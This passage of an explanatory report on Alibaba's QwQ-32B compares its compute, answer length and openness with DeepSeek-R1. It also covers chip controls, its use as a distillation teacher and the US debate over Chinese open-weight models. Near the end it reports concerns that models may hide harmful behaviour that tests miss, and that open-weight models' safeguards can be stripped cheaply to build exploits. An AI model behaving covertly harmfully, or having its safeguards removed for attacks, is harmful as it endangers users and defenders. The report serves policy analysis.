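QwQ-32B is not necessarily faster than R1, either. When a machine serves one user, it has to read all the active parameters from memory for every token, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. At the released precisions, it reads 65 GB per token for QwQ-32B and 37 GB for R1. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend mixture-of-experts models for personal computers. In their example, DeepSeek-V2, which has 21 billion active parameters, generates nearly 20 tokens per second, while dense models of similar ability generate fewer than 10.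 This advantage requires enough memory to hold the whole model, and few personal computers have enough for R1.

### Answer length

QwQ-32B needs only slightly less computation per token than R1, so it loses this advantage if its answers are more than 14% longer, or more than 40% longer on the calculation based on DeepSeek's figures. Two papers measured answer lengths for both models. *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2025) used 422 questions so simple that much smaller models always answer them correctly. *THINK-Bench* (Li, Chang and Wu, 2025) used 1,375 questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and tested QwQ-Plus, the hosted version.

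| Questions | QwQ, tokens per answer | DeepSeek-R1, tokens per answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very simple (Zhang and colleagues) | 720 | 646 | +11% |
| Easier science and mathematics (Li and colleagues) | 3,289 | 2,058 | +60% |
| Harder science and mathematics (Li and colleagues) | 8,198 | 5,540 | +48% |

On the very simple questions, the two models use about the same computation by the simple formula, and QwQ-32B uses a fifth less by the other formula. Across the science and mathematics questions, QwQ-Plus uses a third more computation than R1 by the simple formula and 8% more by the other. Its accuracy is only slightly higher, at 89.6% compared with R1's 88.8%.

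Much of the extra text comes from checking. Li and colleagues found that QwQ-Plus took 2,647 tokens on average to first reach the correct answer and then wrote another 3,092, while R1 took 1,912 and then wrote another 1,883. More than 60% of the difference in length therefore came after QwQ-Plus had found the answer. QwQ-Plus also changed its approach more often, 23 times per question compared with 9 for R1, based on phrases such as "alternatively" and "wait a moment".

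The downloadable QwQ-32B probably writes long answers too. Two other studies compared QwQ with the distilled model that DeepSeek made from the same base. In *The Price of a Second Thought* (2025), QwQ averaged 6,067 tokens on a set of AIME 2024 problems, compared with 4,774 for the distilled model. In *L0-Reasoning Bench* (2025), which has models carry out simple programs step by step, QwQ-32B wrote two to four times as many thinking tokens as the distilled model. Since the two models have the same size and base, QwQ's longer answers must come from the later training.

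R1's advantage of shorter outputs did not last. The updated R1-0528 used 40% more tokens than the original on Artificial Analysis' tests, though it also scored higher.

### The argument from efficiency to chip controls

Some journalists treated QwQ-32B's size as a saving in computation. Pillay wrote that the model reportedly requires "considerably less computing power to develop and to run" than R1. The news site OODA Loop titled an article *Alibaba’s new open source model QwQ-32B matches DeepSeek-R1 with way smaller compute*.

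If QwQ-32B matches R1 at one-twentieth the size, one could argue that strong reasoning needs far less computation than people thought. Limits on the sale of advanced chips to China, and rules that apply only to models trained with a great deal of computation, would then matter less. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* made a similar case about DeepSeek in January 2025, and argued that the controls may even speed up China's progress by pushing Chinese engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently.

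QwQ-32B roughly matches R1 in mathematics and programming, but less closely in knowledge. It has fewer total parameters, but the two models took about as much computation to pretrain and take about as much to run. The cost of R1 itself, which Brookings started from, is therefore a better basis for arguing that strong reasoning has become cheap than the difference in size between the two models.

Even if reasoning did become much cheaper, chips would not necessarily matter less. According to an article in The Wire China, better algorithms have halved the computation needed for a given performance about every eight months over 12 years, a 262,000-fold reduction. Developers did not buy fewer chips as a result. Pillay cites Epoch AI's estimate that each year the computation used to train AI systems grows more than fourfold and algorithms make it three times as effective. A company with ten times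 as many chips can use the same efficient methods and still do ten times as much.

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Pillay in 2025 that high-end chips remain crucial for advanced AI. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) argues that American companies can run far more experiments than their competitors, and that cost estimates for a single training run leave these experiments out. It quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who calls the embargo on advanced chips his company's main constraint. It also suggests that DeepSeek owes some of its efficiency to 10,000 Nvidia chips acquired before the export controls.

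In testimony to the House science committee, the policy analyst Gregory Allen saw some merit in the view that U.S. chip export controls had failed to restrain China's AI sector, but he rejected the view that strong models can be developed and served without huge numbers of advanced chips. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* likewise attributes part of DeepSeek's success to how the United States first applied the controls, and concludes that they can still play a critical role. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, which Nvidia designed to comply with the October 2022 rules, so V3 is a better example of weak early rules than of success without good chips.

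Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organization, told The Cipher Brief that DeepSeek's strategy of following quickly and cheaply is very attractive for price-sensitive applications, though he warned against reading too much into it. Artificial Analysis argued in May 2025 that expanding reinforcement learning takes less computation than expanding pretraining, which helps laboratories with fewer chips. This advantage may be temporary, because OpenAI used ten times as much computation for reinforcement learning on o3 as it did on o1.

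Chip controls also can do little to stop someone from running a 17 GB model on a laptop. They can do more to limit serving the model to millions of people, because QwQ-32B needs about as much computation per answer as R1. The article in The Wire China therefore recommends that the controls cover chips suited to running models, such as Nvidia's H20.

Alibaba's shares rose more than 8% on 6 March 2025 after the release of QwQ-32B, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alibaba shares jump on new open-source QwQ-32B reasoning model* (2025). The rise suggests that investors thought the model was good for Alibaba, but it is weak evidence about whether AI will need fewer chips. That expectation would more naturally show in chip makers' share prices. Singer told Pillay that the stock market generally reacts to releases rather than to the trajectory of the technology, and Pillay notes that the preview of QwQ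 in November 2024 had drawn much less attention. Days before the release, Alibaba itself had committed 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) to AI infrastructure over three years, more than it had invested in AI and cloud computing over the previous decade.

### Later small models

Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Alibaba released in April 2025, is a better example of saving computation. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token, and Alibaba reported performance comparable to QwQ-32B's. It needs about 6 billion FLOP per token, less than a tenth of QwQ-32B's 65 billion. It also saves computation over whole answers, at least on the very simple questions of Zhang and colleagues, where it averaged 638 tokens and QwQ-32B averaged 720. However, it saves hardly any memory. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists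 later versions of the model at 56.9 GiB, or 61 GB, only slightly less than QwQ-32B.

It also appears to have taken less computation to pretrain. Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a fifth of the figure for QwQ-32B's base. This estimate leaves out the larger Qwen3 models that Alibaba distilled to teach the model to reason. The largest of these has 22 billion active parameters and took about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain. A company can spread that computation over many small models, but it still needs the chips to train the teacher.

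By August 2026 a dense model slightly smaller than QwQ-32B had nearly caught up with some of the largest open-weight models. Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 on Artificial Analysis' index, one point behind DeepSeek V4 Pro and the 753-billion-parameter GLM-5.2. It equalled OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, whose size is unknown. Willison called it "a truly astonishing model", and by November he was running it on his laptop.

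This result is stronger evidence than QwQ-32B's launch scores that small models can perform well, because Qwen3.8-27B nearly equals larger models that were current. But it does not measure computation. Qwen3.8-27B needs about 54 billion FLOP per token, not much less than QwQ-32B. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is about ten times as large as Qwen3.8-27B but has only 13 billion active parameters, so it needs about half as much computation per token. Its July 2026 version scored 50 on the same index.

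### Compute thresholds

Some AI rules apply only above a set amount of training computation. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. R1's training took an estimated total of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a model with R1's abilities was already below that threshold before Alibaba released QwQ-32B.

Such thresholds become less reliable as algorithms improve. Epoch AI counts the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, among the models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. If the computation needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a model as good as GPT-4 would have needed only an eighth as much two years later.

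Qwen3.8-27B probably falls below the threshold too. Pretraining a dense model of its size would take about 62 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Pretraining it on the 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba used for Qwen3 would take 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, though reasoning training would add to that. A regulator who relied on computation alone could therefore miss a model that performs almost as well as one with 1.7 trillion parameters.

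The number of models above any fixed compute threshold is also growing. Epoch AI estimates that the first model to use more than 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok-3, from the American company xAI, in February 2025. If the trends it observed continue, there would be around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

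## How open QwQ-32B and its sister models were

Anyone may download QwQ-32B, modify it and sell products based on it, but Alibaba did not publish the data or code needed to train it from scratch. The company released four other reasoning models between November 2024 and March 2025, ranging from equally open to closed.

### Degrees of openness

Developers use "open" for several different arrangements. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) applies it to any model whose developer releases the weights, or parameters. It reserves "fully open-source" for models whose developers also release the training data and code. A developer can also publish weights under a licence that restricts their use. Each row in the table below adds to the one above it.

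| What the developer provides | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|
| A website or paid service | Ask questions and read the answers |
| Weights under a restrictive licence | Run and modify the model on their own machines, within the licence's limits |
| Weights under a permissive licence | Redistribute and sell modified versions without asking |
| Training data and code | Repeat and inspect the training |

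Alibaba uses Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that is also common for ordinary software. Users must include the licence text with any copies they pass on, but they don't have to pay the developer.

None of Alibaba's five reasoning models from this period reached the last row:

| Model | Released | Input | Weights | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | November 2024 | Text | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
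| QVQ-72B-Preview | December 2024 | Text and images | Yes | Qwen licence |
| QwQ-Max-Preview | February 2025 | Text | No | – |
| QwQ-32B | March 2025 | Text | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
| QVQ-Max | March 2025 | Text, images and video | No | – |

### QwQ-32B-Preview

QwQ-32B-Preview was the first reasoning model released under a permissive licence, according to Data Phoenix's *Qwen with Questions QwQ is the latest LLM*. DeepSeek released R1 about two months later. The preview had a context length of about 32,000 tokens, a quarter of QwQ-32B's.

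The Qwen team reported scores of 50.0 on AIME, 90.6 on MATH-500, 65.2 on GPQA and 50.0 on LiveCodeBench. QwQ-32B later scored 7 to 30 points higher on the mathematics and programming tests, but about the same on GPQA Diamond. The test versions may differ, but the pattern fits a training run that concentrated on mathematics and programming, and it may help explain why QwQ-32B trails R1 in science.

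The team openly warned that the preview might switch languages unexpectedly or reason in circles without reaching an answer, and OpenRouter's *QwQ 32B Preview* repeats these warnings. Willison (2024) reports in *QwQ* that on launch day he asked in English for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle, and the model answered in Chinese and wrote for 227 seconds before it produced the picture.

Willison ran the model on his own computer from a 20 GB download. Anyone who kept a copy can still use it, although no provider on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, has served the preview since October 2025.

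### QVQ-72B-Preview and QVQ-Max

QVQ-72B-Preview applies the same kind of reasoning to images. The Qwen team built it on Qwen2-VL-72B, a model that reads both text and images, and published these scores in Qwen's *QVQ-72B-Preview*:

| Test | What it measures | QVQ | Qwen2-VL-72B (its base) | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | University subjects | 70.3 | 64.5 | 69.1 | 77.3 |
| MathVista | Puzzles, graphs and scientific figures | 71.4 | 70.5 | 63.8 | 71.0 |
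| MathVision | Competition mathematics with images | 35.9 | 25.9 | 30.4 | – |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad mathematics and physics | 20.4 | 11.2 | 25.9 | – |

QVQ gained 9 to 10 points over its base on the two competition tests, but less than one point on MathVista. Qwen claimed in its announcement that QVQ was closing the gap with o1 on the three mathematics and science tests, but it gave an o1 score for only one of them, so the table provides little support for that claim. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length, beat QVQ on OlympiadBench.

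The team warned that QVQ can gradually lose track of the image over many reasoning steps and describe things that are not in it. It was also hardly better than its base model at recognizing people, animals or plants, and it could not hold a conversation of more than one turn.

QVQ is less open than the QwQ preview. Its licence file was Apache 2.0 when Willison (2024) first wrote about it in *Trying out QvQ* on 24 December, but just after midnight the team replaced it with Alibaba's own Qwen licence. Willison thought the team was correcting a mistake, since the model's description already listed the Qwen licence. Alibaba Cloud called QVQ "open-sourced", while the Qwen team used the more accurate "open-weight".

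The Qwen team admitted that the December model "had many issues" and presented its successor, QVQ-Max, as the first official version, able to handle video too. The announcement includes no weights or licence. ModelSmarter's *QVQ-Max*, an unofficial copy of Alibaba's price list, lists the model at $1.20 per million input tokens and $4.80 per million output tokens.

### The promise to release QwQ-Max

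The Qwen team announced QwQ-Max-Preview in February 2025. It was based on Qwen2.5-Max, Alibaba's largest model at the time, and people could use it online but not download it. In the announcement, the team promised that Alibaba would soon release QwQ-Max and Qwen2.5-Max under Apache 2.0, along with smaller models such as QwQ-32B.

QwQ-Max-Preview wrote the announcement, so the promise to release the models may not have been entirely Alibaba's. The Qwen team left the model's chain of thought in the post, and it refers to instructions to mention an Apache 2.0 release of QwQ-Max, so that part of the promise came from the staff. The plan to release Qwen2.5-Max appears only in the finished text. The model may have added it, but the team still published it.

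Alibaba released QwQ-32B the following month. It appears never to have released the two large models, because its published models as of December 2026 included neither QwQ-Max nor downloadable weights for Qwen2.5-Max.

### QwQ-32B as a teacher

Supporters of open weights argue that releasing them lets other people build on a model and check its developer's claims. QwQ-32B is a good test of this argument because researchers used it heavily. According to *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), earlier distillation studies commonly used R1 and QwQ as teachers. Alibaba also used QwQ-32B to prepare training data for Qwen3, but it could have done so without releasing the weights.

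The most careful comparison of the two teachers is in *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), which ran more than 1,000 experiments to find out which training data best teaches a small model to reason. Each experiment trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 31,600 questions with worked answers, then tested it on eight benchmarks. To compare teachers, *OpenThoughts* kept the method of choosing questions fixed and changed only the model that wrote the answers.

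| Training questions | Teacher | Average score | Programming | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | QwQ-32B | 44.2 | 29.5 | 58.7 | 44.6 |
| Programming | DeepSeek-R1 | 42.3 | 27.2 | 54.7 | 46.5 |
| Mathematics | QwQ-32B | 44.2 | 10.9 | 71.6 | 53.2 |
| Mathematics | DeepSeek-R1 | 41.6 | 14.9 | 64.8 | 46.7 |

QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1 on average, by 1.9 points with programming questions and 2.6 with mathematics questions. The standard error of each average is 0.4 or 0.5 points, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. R1 still produced the better student in two of the six subject comparisons.

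The result is surprising because R1 outscored QwQ-32B on the researchers' own tests, by 8% on GPQA Diamond and 23% on JEEBench, a set of Indian entrance-exam problems. One possible reason is that the student learned QwQ-32B's style more easily because both models come from the Qwen2.5 family. The experiment cannot test this because every student was a Qwen model.

Guha and colleagues then used QwQ-32B to write answers for a dataset of 1.2 million examples, 850,000 of them in mathematics. OpenThinker3-7B, the model trained on this dataset, scored 53.3 on AIME 2025, compared with 38.0 for the model of the same size that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The choice of teacher explains only part of that gap, since the new dataset was also larger and used better questions.

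The researchers published the dataset as well as the model, which makes OpenThinker3-7B more open than its teacher, QwQ-32B. They needed only QwQ-32B's chains of thought and permission to use them, not its weights. A hosted model that showed its full reasoning could also have worked, if its owner had allowed it.

### Further training on volunteers' computers

Prime Intellect, by contrast, could not have trained INTELLECT-2 without QwQ-32B's weights. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company continued QwQ-32B's reinforcement learning on computers that volunteers contributed over the internet, each of which needed a copy of the model.

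The volunteers' machines wrote answers to mathematics and programming problems, and a central cluster used the results to update the model. The cluster then sent the new 62 GB set of weights to the volunteers, which took about 14 minutes each time. Since anyone could join, the company had to guard against cheating. Its checking software recomputed samples of the work to confirm that a volunteer had run the right model, and a fixed formula assigned the problems so that nobody could pick easy ones.

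The team used a modified version of GRPO on 285,000 problems. It also tried to teach the model to keep to a length that the user requests, with this reward:

total reward = task reward − 0.0003 × |requested length − actual length|

The task reward is again 1 or 0, so a right answer that misses the requested length by 1,000 tokens scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. A right answer that misses it by more than about 3,300 tokens scores less than a wrong answer of the right length.

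After two weeks of runs, the gains were small:

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 76.6 | 78.8 | 78.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 64.8 | 64.9 | 65.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 66.1 | 67.8 | 64.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 66.3 | 66.8 | 71.6 |
| IFEval | 83.4 | 81.5 | 82.7 |

The largest improvement, 2.2 points on AIME 2024, amounts to less than one of the test's 30 problems. The model got slightly worse at following instructions and did not learn to keep to the requested length. But the run showed that volunteers' machines can support reinforcement learning at this scale, which was its main purpose.

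Jaghouar and colleagues also found that, when trained further, QwQ-32B became unstable sooner than the model DeepSeek had distilled from the same base. They suspect QwQ-32B's earlier reinforcement learning was the cause. If so, the finished model was a poor starting point for more reinforcement learning, and the unreleased cold-start checkpoint might have been better.

### What outsiders could check

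The INTELLECT-2 table is also an independent test of Alibaba's claim to match R1. QwQ-32B is within about two points of R1 on every test except GPQA Diamond, where R1 leads by 5.3. Both models score nearly five points lower on AIME 2025 than in Alibaba's results, which suggests that the testing methods differed rather than that Alibaba's results favored QwQ-32B.

Outsiders can test a hosted model in the same way, but its owner can change it between tests. Downloadable weights let everyone test the same version.

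*Compact Reasoning* lists the training data as undisclosed, so outsiders could not repeat or audit the training. The doubts about contamination and distillation remain. The argument for open weights is therefore well supported for building on QwQ-32B, but only partly supported for checking it.

Prime Intellect released the code and data it used to train INTELLECT-2 from QwQ-32B, so others could repeat that stage. They could not repeat the earlier training that produced QwQ-32B from Qwen2.5-32B.

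### Alibaba's later releases

In April 2025, Alibaba merged its reasoning and chat models in Qwen3. Users can switch a Qwen3 model between answering directly and thinking first, and can limit how many tokens it uses to think. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the team further trained a reasoning model on a mixture of answers with and without chains of thought, so that a short command in the prompt selects the mode. This made a separate QwQ line unnecessary, which may be why Alibaba never released QwQ-Max.

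All the Qwen3 models in that first release came with weights under Apache 2.0, including the largest. Later releases were more mixed:

| Model | Date | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | Hosted only |
| Qwen3.5 | February 2026 | Apache 2.0; the Plus version is hosted only |
| Qwen3.7-Max and Plus | May and June 2026 | Hosted only |
| Qwen3.8, 2.4 trillion parameters | August 2026 | Weights, with a revenue condition |
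| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | Hosted only at launch |

Companies that offer the largest Qwen3.8 model as a service need a commercial licence from Alibaba if their revenue is above $50 million in 12 months. The model's downloadable version also lacks image input and the option to answer without thinking. The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B has both.

Alibaba has usually given away its small and medium models and kept more control over its largest, and QwQ-32B and QwQ-Max fit this pattern. It was already doing this in 2024, when the 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 carried Alibaba's own licences, while most of the smaller ones were under Apache 2.0. The first Qwen3 release, in 2025, was an exception.

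Money is a plausible reason for not releasing the best model's weights. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Chinese laboratories earn little at home from text models and increasingly depend on customers abroad. A free copy of the best model would compete with the paid service those customers use. DeepSeek, which is partly state-owned and has no conventional business model, intends to keep releasing its weights.

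### The debate over Chinese open-weight models

American companies use these models because they are cheap and easy to adapt. Airbnb runs customized Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One powers an assistant for guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, and neither it nor Airbnb has paid any Chinese developer.

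Other companies sell products based on Chinese model weights. Yicai Global's opinion article *China’s Open, Application-Focused AI Framework Is Winning Over Global Enterprises* gives the example of Thomson Reuters, which reportedly spent $40 million building its own model on Qwen. A company could not safely invest that much in a model that its owner might withdraw.

In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China argued against the models in a joint report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They compare the models to the Huawei and ZTE network equipment that small American carriers bought because it was affordable. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. The chairmen expect AI models to be harder to remove, because companies can rename them and build them into other products without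 disclosing their origin.

Their concern about dependence applies more to future models than to those companies already have. Alibaba cannot revoke the Apache licence on existing copies of QwQ-32B, but it can put stricter terms on the next model, as it did with the largest Qwen3.8. The House Homeland Security Committee says Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. Switching also takes time. IANS reports that DoorDash would need about six months to replace one model in a larger system.

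The committees accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China, but they also worry that a model could behave in harmful ways that ordinary tests miss. Buyers can test QwQ-32B's answers, but they cannot look for the source of a suspicious one because Alibaba chose not to publish the training data. Publishing it would help inspectors look for hidden faults but would not guarantee that they found them.

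The chairmen also accuse major Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and train on them. Nobody outside Alibaba can tell whether QwQ-32B was trained this way.

Their most serious warning is about cyberattacks. An American developer reported in September 2026 that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete software exploits on its own. It performed about as well as an American model that its developer had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that removing such a model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computation.

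This is a strong argument against releasing the weights of very capable models, but it applies to American weights as much as to Chinese ones. It also does little to justify restrictions on American companies, since attackers can download the same files whatever those companies do.

The chairmen's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, requiring a record of the AI components in a product, and building American open-weight models, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) reports that large American technology companies had already opposed broad restrictions in July. An American alternative would reduce the dependence on China that worries the chairmen, but if it were as capable as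 Zhipu's model, attackers could use it in the same way.
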